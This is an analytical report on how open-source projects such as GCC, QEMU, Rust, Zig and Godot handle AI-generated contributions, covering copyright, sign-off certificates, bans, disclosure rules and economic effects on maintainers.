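For most projects, losing copyright in some generated code matters little. One unowned function in a large body of human-written code doesn't release the rest, and anyone who takes the whole program still needs the licence. The MIT licence imposes few conditions, so a project that uses it has little to lose. The risk is serious for a copyleft project in which agents write most of the new code, because the protected share shrinks every year and nobody may have recorded which lines people wrote. Businesses are documenting what their engineers contributed and relying more on trade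 secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. An open-source project can keep the same records, but its published code can't be a trade secret.

### Signing the certificate

A vibe coder who signs off the date filter under the Developer Certificate of Origin needs at least one of the certificate's three alternative clauses to be true of that code. *Code provenance*, a policy page from QEMU, a project that emulates computers in software, gives the exact wording of the clauses.

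Under clause (a), she certifies that she created the contribution "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the project's licence. The first part is lenient, and someone who described the filter and chose among versions could argue that she created part of it. The second part is unqualified. She probably has the right to submit the code if the model invented it, because nobody else owns it. If the model reproduced someone's GPL code in an MIT project, she doesn't, and she has no way to tell whether it did.

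Clause (b), which covers work based on earlier work, is less strict, because the contributor vouches for the earlier licence only "to the best of my knowledge". But she still has to be able to identify the earlier work. For generated code, that would be the relevant part of a training set she has never seen, which contains code under many licences, some of them incompatible with each other.

Clause (c) of the Developer Certificate of Origin covers code that another person has already certified. A model isn't a person, so a contributor can't use that clause for code a model generated. She can still agree to the clause about the public record.

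So the honest choice is clause (a), assuming no copying occurred. QEMU's *docs*, the proposal behind that project's ban, says a contributor can't credibly claim to meet clause (b) or (c).

Reading generated code does little to rule out copying. A developer who reads every line can tell whether the code is correct, but not whether it matches a file in a repository she has never opened. She might notice a stranger's name in a comment or a style that doesn't fit, and any part she rewrites is her own. Otherwise, she is guessing about the code's origin when she signs off on it, just as a vibe coder is. The copying risk is a reason for caution about all generated code, and it gives a project little reason to single out code that its contributor hasn't read.

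Programmers have always signed off on their contributions with some uncertainty. Someone who spent years on a GPL codebase may reproduce a routine from memory without noticing, and nobody has asked her to prove that she didn't. But she usually knows whether she had another project's file open while she typed. The sign-off was informative mainly because it ruled out that kind of copying, and a contributor who uses a model can't rule out that the model reproduced another project's code.

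### GCC's fifteen lines

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), the copyleft compiler that builds much of the software on Linux systems, wrote a policy in response to these worries. Its steering committee approved a working group led by Jonathan Wakely in April 2026, after contributors had begun sending code written with LLMs and asking whether this was allowed (GCC, 2026). The committee adopted the policy in July.

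The central rule in GCC's *AI Policy* is that the project declines any "legally significant" contribution that includes or derives from LLM output. The GNU project's guidelines for maintainers put legal significance at around 15 lines of code or text. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* explains that smaller edits don't count by themselves, but several from the same person can add up. The threshold is a rule of thumb, as no statute says that copyright begins at 15 lines, and a short but original passage can have protection. GNU maintainers used it long before LLMs to decide which contributors' changes needed legal paperwork.

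In practice, a maintainer may accept a three-line correction from an agent if the commit is marked and meets the usual standards, but doesn't have to. A forty-line optimisation is not acceptable, however good it is, and retyping it by hand doesn't help because the result still derives from generated content. If the agent only explains where the bug is and the contributor works out and writes the fix herself, GCC's exemption for research, analysis and debugging applies, so long as none of the output goes into the patch. Cases between retyping the agent's code and writing an independent fix are open to argument. A contributor who has seen the model's fix will find it hard to write a different one, especially if there is only one sensible way to fix the bug.

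GCC's policy exempts test cases of any length. GCC doesn't give a reason, but accepting the risk there is sensible because tests aren't part of the compiler that people install, and a maintainer can delete a suspect one without breaking other code. The policy also exempts code that GCC imports from other projects, with the library libsanitizer as its example. Libsanitizer comes from LLVM, which accepts AI-assisted work, so generated code can enter GCC's repository this way without breaking the rule.

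GCC's policy also has rules on matters other than copyright. A human who understands the change must submit it and be ready to answer questions, and a human must decide whether to accept it. Commits that contain generated content need an "Assisted-by" trailer, and only a human may add the sign-off. Contributors may use AI for translation, spelling, screen reading and help with reviewing patches, if they check the result. GCC asks its community to assume good faith when people haven't yet followed the rules. It calls the policy its position "for the time being" and will review it by the start of 2027.

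### QEMU's ban and its end

QEMU went further than GCC and based its refusal directly on the DCO. It reasoned that contributors must understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit, and that no one can sign the DCO for AI output because its status is unsettled. The project declined any contribution it knew or suspected involved AI, including tests and one-line fixes, but allowed contributors to use AI for research or debugging.

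QEMU's developers looked for cases in which a contributor could honestly sign a patch containing generated code. One of their proposals, *code-provenance*, suggested two. The generated part might not be creative, as when a model renames a field in 200 places, so no one could own the copyright in it. Or the creative part might be so specific to QEMU that it must have come from the prompt, not from code the model had copied. Bonzini acknowledged in *docs/code-provenance* that exceptions like these don't solve the copyright problem. They rest on a position that a reasonable contributor could hold, and the project says it is comfortable with the argument. In August 2026 the list of approved exceptions was still empty.

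By then Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer who works for Red Hat, had proposed relaxing the ban itself. Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, argued that trouble had become less likely, since other projects had accepted AI-assisted code without serious legal consequences, but he didn't claim that the law had become clear. He thought courts and officials were converging on the view that LLM output has no copyright, but said this hardly mattered for the DCO, which concerns the right to contribute rather than who was creative. He still considered accidental copying an open question.

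He proposed allowing generated code where it would be easy to remove: mechanical changes, tests, documentation, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Core code that other parts depend on would stay off-limits unless a maintainer agreed beforehand. Peter Maydell, another maintainer, objected to that exception. He asked why one maintainer should be able to waive the limit for the whole project if the aim is to limit the damage from a tainted contribution. Michael Tsirkin suggested that a maintainer could judge when code was too specific to QEMU to be a copy. I think Maydell's argument is stronger, at least for large changes, because a maintainer who knows QEMU well may still never have seen the code that a model copied.

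QEMU relaxed its ban in December 2026 and now accepts small generated changes if they are labeled to show what the AI did, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The person who submits the code takes responsibility for it. The developers haven't agreed on large changes and have postponed that decision.

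### A rewrite that changed the licence

The dispute over chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses, involves both copying and ownership. Mark Pilgrim published chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence that lets any program use the library but requires modified versions of it to stay under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet since 2012, rewrote it from scratch with Claude and released the result as version 7.0.0 in March 2026 under the MIT licence.

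Pilgrim, who had left the project long before, opened an issue saying that the maintainers had no right to do this. He argued that because they had spent years with the original code, the rewrite was a modified version regardless of the tool used. He pointed out that the rewrite wasn't done in a "clean room", where one group studies a program and writes a specification, and a second group that has never seen the program builds a new one from that specification.

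Blanchard agreed that he had not kept that separation, but said its purpose is to ensure that the new code doesn't derive from the old, which he could show directly. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. A plagiarism detector found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one, whereas earlier releases commonly matched each other at 80% or more. He also said he had reviewed and tested every part, so this wasn't vibe coding in the strict sense.

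The similarity figure is good evidence against copied passages but weaker evidence against subtler borrowing. A tool that compares the structure of source files could miss, for example, that a rewrite organises its detection rules the way the original does. Blanchard's long exposure to the original, and the likelihood that Claude had trained on it, make it hard to say that nobody involved had seen it. Willison, who wrote about the dispute that week, leaned towards thinking the rewrite legitimate but found both sides credible.

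The more of the rewrite Claude did, the easier it is for Blanchard to say that he didn't copy Pilgrim, but the harder it is for him to say that he owns the result. If nobody owns it, the MIT licence on it has no more legal force than a copyleft licence would.

The chardet rewrite may matter more to copyleft than the occasional function that nobody holds copyright in. Rewriting a library to escape its licence used to take months of skilled work, so few people did it. If an agent can do it in days and the result is lawful, anyone who finds a copyleft licence inconvenient can avoid it by having the library rewritten. A project's AI contribution policy wouldn't prevent this, because the rewriting can happen in another repository.

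### Projects that accept the risk

Projects that accept generated code mostly rely on a human signature. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted patches if a person signs them, and that Linus Torvalds called a ban on AI "utterly stupid". The argument for relying on signatures is that the Developer Certificate of Origin has never required contributors to invent each line, and that many routine patches contain nothing anyone could own. The signer takes responsibility, and the project removes any copied passage that turns up. Debian left the legal question open.

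Red Hat, which sells software built on the kernel and QEMU, also judged the risk acceptable, though it conceded in a passage Bonzini quotes that occasional replication "cannot be ignored". But Bonzini noted that a community of individual developers doesn't have a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract it for a long time.

As of early December 2026, no open-source project appears to have been sued over an AI-assisted contribution. This is only partly reassuring, because plaintiffs have gone after companies with money, and a volunteer project has little. SCO, for example, sued IBM and not the Linux kernel's developers. Copying is also hard to discover, and US copyright owners generally have three years to sue, which many courts count from the date of discovery.

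If someone makes a legal claim over generated code, the project will first have to find that code and everything built on it. A commit trailer that records AI use makes the search easier, but in October 2026 the Linux kernel's maintainers decided that they no longer had to declare AI use in their own work.

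## Which projects refuse AI-written code, and on what grounds?

Two operating-system projects decided in the spring of 2024, long before coding agents were much use, not to take this risk. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted unanimously on 14 April to forbid contributions made with the help of natural-language AI tools, as Górny announced in *AI policy approved* (2024). Gentoo's policy page gives copyright as one reason. Another is that models produce plausible but meaningless content, and catching their mistakes takes unfair effort from developers and users. The page also objects to the AI business for training on other people's work without permission, using a lot of energy and water, harming employees and the quality of services, and helping spammers and scammers.

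Gentoo's ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself. The distribution still packages software whose developers used AI. This exemption is large because most of what a distribution ships comes from other projects.

NetBSD, a free Unix-like system, followed a month later. *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), an entry in its bug tracker, records a developer adding a paragraph to the rules for people who can commit code. The rules already forbade committing "tainted" code, meaning code whose licence or authorship the committer couldn't vouch for. Under the new paragraph, generated code is presumed tainted and can't be committed without prior written approval from core, the group that runs the project. NetBSD's only stated concern is where the code came from.

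Neither Gentoo nor NetBSD seems to have changed its policy since. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), an analyst firm's survey of policies, still listed both among the projects with bans in the spring of 2026. In February, a participant in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), a Debian mailing-list thread, cited Gentoo's ban as a precedent. Gentoo has also begun to leave GitHub, mainly because of what it called "continued attempts to force Copilot usage for our repositories", according to heise online's *Too much Copilot*. In *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, a forum user describes installing NetBSD in case FreeBSD's policy turned out to be weaker than NetBSD's.

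Early bans came mostly from low-level system projects like these. RedMonk found that bans had since spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP, to games and game engines, and to Forgejo, the software behind some code-hosting platforms.

### What the current texts refuse

Projects that say they don't accept AI can mean very different things. On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a catalogue of AI contribution policies, listed 22 projects with bans and quoted the main sentence of each ban. The most popular of these projects is Immich, a program for storing photos and videos on your own server, with almost 119,000 stars on GitHub. QEMU, also on the list, has since relaxed its ban.

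The table compares six of the bans with two partial refusals. The rows for Zig, Rust and Godot follow Zig's *Code of Conduct*, the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* and the plans announced in Godot (2026). The other rows follow the wording and scope in the catalogue. A dash means the quoted rule doesn't settle the point.

| Project | What it refuses | Whom the rule binds | AI output that a person has edited | What it allows |
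|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zig (programming language) | Code, prose, spelling fixes, translation, shared brainstorming, bug-finding | Everyone in the project's own spaces | Refused, even as a paraphrase | Posts in any language, untranslated |
| stb (C and C++ libraries) | Code, documentation, and any code or bug report that an AI has reviewed | Everyone who submits | Refused | Nothing |
| Servo (web engine) | Any contribution that includes generated content | All contributors | – | – |
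| Redox OS (operating system) | Generated code, documentation and issues | All contributors | – | – |
| Immich (photo server) | Generated pull requests | Everyone who opens one | – | – |
| Meilisearch (search engine) | Code, tests, documentation, descriptions, comments | Outside contributors | – | Its own team's work |
| Godot (game engine) | Agents, vibe coding, substantial generated code, generated messages | All contributors, with extra limits on new ones | – | Code completion and similar small jobs, machine translation |
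| Rust (main repository) | Generated comments, documentation and error messages, and most generated code | All contributors, with more freedom for members | Still counts as generated | Private use; trivial changes and bug-finding if disclosed |

Zig's rules are among the strictest. Contributors may not ask a chatbot for advice on a comment, even if they write the comment themselves, and nobody may discuss chatbots in the project's spaces. Zig asks people who don't write English well to post in their own language and let readers choose their own translation tools. This removes an important excuse for generated text without excluding people who need translation, though it makes a little more work for readers.

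The ban on using AI to find bugs, which Zig and stb share, has the biggest potential downside. AI analysis has found many real bugs in curl, but under its rule, stb would reject an accurate report if a model helped produce it. A small project that couldn't handle curl's volume of reports might consider this a reasonable tradeoff.

Small differences in wording can determine whether a project accepts code written with a little AI help. Libvips, an image-processing library, refuses anything made "in whole or in part" with generative AI, while pdfcpu, a tool for PDF files, refuses only work that AI created "substantially". If the programmer who wrote the date filter had accepted one line suggested by autocomplete, she would have broken libvips's rule but not pdfcpu's. Some projects, including the game framework MonoGame, also ban AI-generated artwork, as does the *Generative AI Policy* of elementary,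 a Linux distribution known for its visual design.

A rule that applies only to outsiders probably doesn't exist for ethical or legal reasons. AI-generated code from a Meilisearch employee takes as much electricity to produce as a stranger's, and its copyright is just as uncertain, but the team knows its employees and can ask them about their code later. The maintainers of awesome-claude-skills, a curated list of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude, are also unlikely to object to AI on principle. They now refuse AI-assisted pull requests because they received too many.

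### Rust's experiment

The programming language Rust has the most detailed of the partial refusals. In the summer of 2026, five of its teams adopted a policy for the repository that holds its compiler and standard library. Nelson (2026), who originally wrote the policy, explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that Rust works by consensus and has no leader who could ban or allow LLMs. Its members disagree deeply, and the policy isn't the project's official position on AI.

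Broadly, people may use LLMs to answer questions, check and suggest, "but not to create". Anything that only the contributor sees is allowed without disclosure. She may ask for several solutions, learn from them, and then write her own from scratch. Zig wouldn't accept that, and GCC accepts it only if none of the output ends up in the patch.

Rust's policy classes generated code that a contributor wants reviewed as an "experiment". The contributor must first find a reviewer who agrees to look at an LLM-created change, and both must commit to understanding it fully. The change needs tests, however hard they are to write. It must also be very unlikely to make the compiler unsound, meaning it would accept programs that break the language's safety guarantees. Members of the Rust organisation are exempt from this last condition, though the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption.

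Under the policy, editing generated text doesn't make it the contributor's own, because the first draft sets the style, and style is hard to change afterwards. The Rust repository's instructions for coding agents repeat this rule and tell an agent to stop when a rule forbids the work, even if its user confirms the request or promises to edit the result later. This is a sensible precaution, because an agent will probably read the contribution policies even if its user doesn't.

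The policy also has a "circuit breaker". If more than half of the pull requests merged in six weeks are LLM-created, the project stops merging new ones for at least ten days, or longer if the share is not yet back below half. The number is arbitrary, but the pause would force a discussion about whether people who choose not to use AI can still take part.

Some contributors found the boundaries unclear. In the discussion thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, one asked whether the rules forbid dictating code to speech-recognition software that uses an LLM to correct misheard words. A ban would be a serious problem for people who can't type easily. Dictated code doesn't seem to fit the policy's definition of generated text, since the person creates the text and the model corrects it. But dictation isn't on the policy's list of allowed uses, and contributors with disabilities shouldn't have to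 argue in public that it's allowed.

### Godot's new rules

Godot, a free game engine, already discouraged AI use. Its *Pull request rules and guidelines* forbade only work made entirely by AI. Contributors could use AI if they disclosed it and proofread and improved the result. They could still submit code they didn't fully understand if they admitted this and tested the code rigorously.

Godot announced a stricter policy in the summer of 2026, which Outlook Respawn's *Godot Bans AI-Generated Code With Stricter Contributor Rules* (2026) reported on 4 July. Contributors must write all their code themselves, using AI only for small jobs such as completing a line or writing a search pattern, and must disclose that use. Using autonomous agents or vibe coding still leads to an automatic ban from the repository. Contributors may not use AI to write messages to maintainers, but may use machine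 translation if a human wrote the original.

Godot's new rules require contributors with three or fewer merged pull requests to get explicit permission before they add a feature or substantially restructure code, whether or not they used AI. Godot wants them to start with bug fixes and documentation, so that they learn the codebase and maintainers get to know them. The project had too few reviewers long before LLMs, and admits it had been ignoring the problem. It says AI-generated contributions made the shortage impossible to ignore and demoralised reviewers, who had been willing to do tedious work because they thought they were teaching somebody.

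### Projects that changed their minds

Meilisearch has tightened its rules as well. *Add AI usage disclosure guidelines to CONTRIBUTING.md* (meili-bot, 2026), a pull request merged on 19 January 2026, accepted AI-assisted work if the contributor disclosed it. Meilisearch's *Contributing*, the guide for its JavaScript client, has a similar rule and suggests that a note such as "Used GitHub Copilot for autocompletion" is enough. By November the main repository refused all generated content from outsiders, including comments on issues. Presumably the disclosure rule hadn't worked well enough there for the team to keep it.

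Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reported on 22 November that Libreboot, which makes free software for starting up a computer, had replaced its total ban on AI-generated contributions with a policy of reducing them, with exceptions when necessary. QEMU partly relaxed its own ban within weeks of that.

Better models could explain why a project would loosen or tighten its policy on AI-written code. A ban now excludes useful patches, but better models also produce more plausible patches that someone has to read. If bad code were the only reason for refusing AI, though, bans should be disappearing by now. Several of the remaining arguments would apply even if every generated patch were correct.

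### Betting on people

Zig's bet on contributors, described earlier, is a reason to refuse even good generated code. Cro writes that a maintainer can often make a change with less effort than it takes to help a newcomer finish it. Zig's maintainers help anyway, hoping the newcomer will stay. He mentions Ryan Liptak, whose work lets Zig compile the files that give Windows programs their icons, and Frank Denis, who contributed much of the cryptography in the standard library and whose work Cro considers invaluable.

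The earlier break-even calculation left out this later work. Including it gives:

*chance of merging × time saved by a merge + chance that the person stays × value of their later work > time spent on the review*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that coaching a newcomer through a first patch takes two hours, that the patch is sure to be merged and saves the maintainer 40 minutes, and that a contributor who stays will eventually save the project 60 hours. If one newcomer in twenty stays, their later work saves three hours on average, so the coaching easily saves more time than it takes. If only one in a hundred people who relay a model's answers stays, their later work saves 36 minutes on average. With the 40 minutes from the patch, that makes 76 minutes, which is less than the two hours spent coaching even though the patch was fine. The argument therefore depends much more on who stays than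 on the quality of the code.

Cro's other premise is that reviewers' time is scarce. Zig receives far more pull requests than its core team can handle, and good ones have waited so long that the contributors may have lost interest. A project that has to turn people away anyway can accept a crude rule that also excludes some good contributors. Willison, who uses coding agents every day, called Cro's essay the best explanation he had seen of a blanket ban.

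The argument is weakest in assuming that people who use AI are less likely to learn and stay. Someone who pastes review comments into a chatbot probably won't learn much, but a newcomer who uses an agent to find her way around a large codebase may understand it sooner. curl's recent newcomers are evidence against the assumption, but nobody has published a comparison of how often newcomers with and without AI come back. Rust's experiment is meant to help by tracking whether people who submit LLM-created changes learn and contribute again.

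A project can also value newcomers without banning AI. *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, a thread on the developer forum of the 3D program Blender, accepts that teaching a new developer can be worthwhile even when the reviewer could make the change faster alone. It concludes that reviewers should know whether they are working with a human, so they can decide when to put effort into teaching. This would let a reviewer coach an AI user who asks good questions and ignore one who doesn't. It would also require contributors to be honest about their AI use, which Zig's contributors weren't always.

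In a short blog post, *Zig's anti-LLM contribution policy*, De Deyne (2026) finds the ban an interesting fit for a programming language, where changes need deep knowledge and careful intent, but doubts that it makes sense for most projects. That seems right, because many projects have few contributors to choose from. If an app with one maintainer and four outside patches a year refuses a date filter written with AI, it may go without the filter.

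Godot adds that LLMs can't learn from a reviewer's feedback. This is true of the model itself, which won't become a maintainer, and that is what matters to Godot. But a project can write recurring corrections into a file that agents read before they start, which may help later agents avoid the same mistakes. Maintainers may find this useful and still not want to spend their free time on it. Godot's complaint about demoralised volunteers is harder to answer than its claim about learning, because people who review for the pleasure of teaching may stop if nobody is learning.

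### An economic model of vibe coding

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argues that vibe coding can harm open-source projects even without AI-written pull requests. Most open-source developers get little direct payment. They benefit when people visit their site, read the documentation, report bugs and learn their names, because this leads to jobs, consulting work and sales of paid extras. If a coding agent chooses and installs a package, the person who uses it may never learn that it exists.

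Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling websites, kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation were down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%. One study found that activity on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in places with limited access to ChatGPT.

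The model has two groups, developers and users. Developers put resources into building a package before they know how good it will be. Once they know, they decide whether to publish it, which takes extra work on packaging, documentation and upkeep. They publish if the reward from users justifies that extra work. Users choose a package and then either use it directly or let an agent handle it. Under what the paper calls the traditional business model, only direct use rewards developers, so if a share *v* of use goes through agents, the reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of what it was.

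Agents also make existing packages easier to use, which makes new software cheaper to build. In the model, usefulness rises by a factor of

(1 − *v*)^(−1/θ)

where θ measures how readily people switch between direct use and an agent. With *v* at 70% and θ at 3, packages become about 1.5 times as useful and the cost of developing a new one falls by about 12%. But the reward per user falls by 70%.

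The loss therefore outweighs the gain. The number of published packages is proportional to 1 − *v*, so it falls by 70%. With the paper's preferred values for the other parameters, its formulas imply that the number of developers who start a package falls by about 74% and that users end up about 36% worse off, even though the agents are better. The reward per user could fall by at most 11% without reducing the number of developers. If all the income depended on use, agent users would therefore have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users do.

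In the paper's model, if only developers use AI in the short run and everyone else still reads the documentation, more developers start packages and average quality rises. The damage there comes from losing contact with users, not from AI-written code.

The size of the long-run losses depends on numbers that nobody knows well. In the model, people switch between direct use and an agent more readily than between one package and another. If the opposite were true, users would end up better off even with fewer packages. The figure for switching between packages comes from a study of console video games, and the figure for agents comes from experiments with older coding assistants. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the losses would be smaller if people adopted agents because agents are very productive, and not because switching is easy.

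The assumption about rewards doesn't hold everywhere either. Companies pay employees to work on many large projects, and the paper cites an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as labour. Tailwind was unusually exposed to a drop in visits because it depended on visitors discovering its paid products. Nor has AI reduced every kind of engagement. A project may receive more patches even as fewer people read its documentation, and in 2026 curl got more reports and contributors than its team could easily handle.

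Even if the model is right, it gives a project little reason to refuse AI-written code. It doesn't include outside contributors, and refusing their AI-generated patches wouldn't stop anyone's agent from installing the package. A ban could even reduce engagement, as when Godot rejected de Icaza's fix and he kept his other improvements to himself. Koren and colleagues write that the solution "is not to slow AI adoption". They propose that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents use their packages, much as music services pay artists. They also propose grants and other funding that doesn't depend on visits.

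### Objections to the AI industry

Some projects refuse AI because of how companies build and run it, so better code would not change their position. The Rust project deliberately avoided this argument. DeVault (2026), in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, quotes the rules for commenting on the proposal, which barred discussion of the long-term social and economic effects of LLMs, their environmental impact, the copyright status of their output, and moral judgements about people who use them. This probably helped a divided project agree on a policy, but the policy does not address the objections of members who think any use of AI is wrong.

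One ethical ground is that companies trained models on people's work without asking them. Buquet added a clause to *CONTRIBUTING*, the rules for contributing to the chat software library xmpp-rs, that refuses changes made with "AI" tools because the models were trained without respect for the owners of the training material. The clause, copied from another project's code of conduct, also objects to the low pay of workers who filter abhorrent content out of the training data. The argument is that people who use a model benefit from these wrongs and encourage more of them, and that a volunteer project is free to refuse to take part.

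Not every open-source author feels wronged. Walter Bright, who created the programming language D, wrote that he personally doesn't care if Copilot trains on D's code. In the same exchange, quoted in Schveighoffer (2026), *D should follow*, Lance Bachmeier called such training a good thing because D's developers chose the Boost licence to be as flexible as possible. He worried that Microsoft might keep other AI companies from training on code hosted on GitHub. This is a good reply for people who chose permissive licences, but it doesn't apply to an author who chose a copyleft licence so that others would have to share what they built from her work, and it doesn't address the workers.

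Gentoo makes a similar argument about energy and water. Running models uses both, so people shouldn't run them for work they could do without. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026), written for the association behind the code-hosting platform Codeberg, adds that LLMs burden even people who never subscribe to them. Gentoo doesn't say how much energy a generated patch takes, which matters because an hour of human programming uses electricity too. By the time a maintainer sees a generated patch, the contributor has already used the energy, so a ban saves energy only if it stops people from generating more patches.

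People usually answer objections about training data and electricity by pointing out that one project's refusal can't do much about either. Petridis, a GNOME developer, thinks in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* (2026) that a project's statement of refusal is meant to shape social norms, and that other projects have missed this. On that view, a ban can succeed without changing an AI company's behaviour if it changes what contributors consider acceptable. But then a project should expect to lose contributors who don't share the norm, and it ought to state its moral reasons openly, because a newcomer who reads only about code quality will reasonably conclude that good generated code is welcome.

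Dependence on commercial tools is a more practical worry. If a project comes to rely on agents to maintain its pace, people who can't afford a subscription will struggle to keep up, and the companies that sell the agents can raise prices or withdraw the products. The Rust Project calls this danger "pay-to-play" in its policy. Free-software developers have long tried to avoid needing proprietary tools to work on free software. A maintainer like de Icaza, who pays for the models that check his contributors' patches, reduces the problem for them but still faces it himself.

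A project can guard against this without refusing AI. Rust requires its documentation to be written for people first, limits instructions for agents to summarising that documentation, and forbids any process that needs an LLM. Together with the limit on the share of generated changes, these rules protect contributors who don't use AI from those who do. Rust still depends on GitHub, which hosts its repository and sells Copilot.

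## What do projects that accept AI help ask for instead?

Rust accepts so little generated code that its policy is close to a ban. Most projects with written rules allow AI use with conditions. The wording varies a lot, but the same half-dozen conditions keep coming up, and only one of them rules out vibe coding.

### 281 policies

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) counts how common each condition is. The researchers searched the 2,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub for rules about AI, looking in dedicated policy files, contribution guides and the instruction files that coding agents read. They found rules in 245 and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, LLVM and Zig. Each researcher classified a third of the 281 policies. Two of them also classified 30 policies separately and agreed on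 162 of 180 judgements.

| Use of AI | Permitted | Encouraged | Forbidden | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 76.2% | 7.1% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Comments and discussion | 13.9% | 0.7% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Issues, bug and security reports | 15.7% | 1.1% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code, and 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the change. Almost half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, and 43.4% make them responsible for whatever they submit. No policy releases contributors from that responsibility, though more than half don't mention it.

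These percentages describe only well-known projects with written policies. About seven in eight of the popular repositories had no policy that the search found, and smaller projects may have different needs. Policies also change quickly. Hora and colleagues quote Meilisearch's disclosure rule from August, but by November Meilisearch was refusing all AI-generated work from outsiders. Of the 92 dedicated policy files that the researchers tracked, 84 were created in 2026 and about half had already changed.

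They also see no early sign of a move towards restriction, because an earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that only 78% allowed AI. That comparison is weak because the categories clearly changed between the studies. The earlier study put 51% of policies in a group that "welcome" AI, while the later one found only 7.1% that "encourage" it. The earlier study also grouped projects that only discourage AI, such as the social network Mastodon, with those that forbid it.

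*To Ban or not to Ban?* sorts 67 projects by their reasoning. In February 2026, 40 of them accepted AI under special conditions, 14 refused it, and 13 relied on their existing quality rules for all contributions. The researchers chose projects for variety and didn't try to estimate how common each approach is, though they found that projects usually set conditions. Even among the 40 with special conditions, 43% excluded some kinds of AI use, such as fully generated pull requests.

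### Understanding the change

The policy of Ghostty, a terminal emulator, is that a human "must fully understand all code". Under this policy, people should not contribute unless they can explain, without an AI tool's help, what their changes do and how they fit into the rest of the program. This excludes anyone who pastes a reviewer's question into a chatbot and pastes back the answer.

This is the condition that rules out vibe coding almost by definition, since a vibe coder hasn't read or understood the code. Contributors may still have an agent write every line. The developer who found the missing day in the date filter would pass, and so would a beginner who spent an evening having a model explain the diff until she could explain it herself.

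It is harder to say how much understanding is enough. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, expect contributors to be able to explain "every line of the code". That is easy for a 15-line fix. But Willison, who has been programming for decades, no longer reads every line his agents write for routine work. A strict reading of the rule would exclude some of the work experienced developers now do every day, and they may well decide the rule can't be meant for them.

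### Testing it

Kornia, a computer-vision library, won't consider a change to how the software behaves unless the pull request includes "a pasted snippet of the local test logs". It also asks for a reference to an existing library so that reviewers can compare the new code with it. These requirements help catch changes that look finished but don't work. Maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, described AI-assisted submissions that "looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did".

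A vibe coder can easily meet this condition, because her agent will run the tests and paste the log. The log shows that the code ran, which removes the worst submissions, but the date filter that omits 31 March could still come with passing tests.

Some evidence is much stronger. LLVM's policy gives the example of a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks mathematically whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning. With such a proof, a reviewer hardly needs to rely on the contributor's understanding to know the change is correct. Most software has no such tool, and a proof of correctness wouldn't show whether users want the filter.

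### Disclosing the use of AI

The contribution guide of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, requires people who used AI tools to disclose this in their pull request description. Deno doesn't penalise AI use, but it rejects pull requests if it suspects that somebody hid it. Disclosure is meant to help reviewers decide how closely to check a contribution. The maintainers of GitHub's Spec Kit, a set of tools for planning work with coding agents, explain that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply".

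Projects agree much less on what to disclose and where. Of the 105 places for disclosure that Hora and colleagues found named in the policies, 68 were the pull request's description and 28 the commit message. Of 122 requirements about content, 56 were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the agent's name, 16 for the extent of use and 9 for the model's version. Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts a "Co-Authored-By" trailer, which some agents add by default. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, asks for "Assisted-by" instead and doesn't allow "Co-Authored-By". Requests, a Python package, tells contributors to remove any trailer that credits an LLM as co-author.

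Other projects ask for disclosure only if AI wrote a "significant" part of the work, and contributors have to guess what counts as significant. Thirteen policies say that disclosure isn't necessary. The ClickHouse database project considers AI an ordinary tool, like a keyboard.

A few projects ask contributors to state how much of a change AI wrote. PicoClaw, an AI assistant, has three levels: mostly human-written, mostly AI-generated with significant changes by the contributor, and fully AI-generated. But PicoClaw defines "fully AI-generated" code as code that the contributor has reviewed and validated, so it has no level for a change that nobody read. Kornia's top level covers any change that an agent mostly wrote, whether or not anyone read it. Disclosure therefore doesn't exclude vibe coding, and on most forms an honest vibe coder and a careful developer would give the same answer.

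### Writing in your own words

Bitcoin's main software project says that anyone who reports a problem should be able to describe it in their own words. The database project DuckDB expects people to write their own comments and may hide those it believes an AI wrote.

Many projects accept generated code but refuse generated messages. A maintainer can run and test code, whoever wrote it, but she reads a reply largely to find out what the contributor knows, and she can't learn that from a generated one. Generated text is also often long. Maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, complained of pull request descriptions that were "nearly-verbatim descriptions of the code diff".

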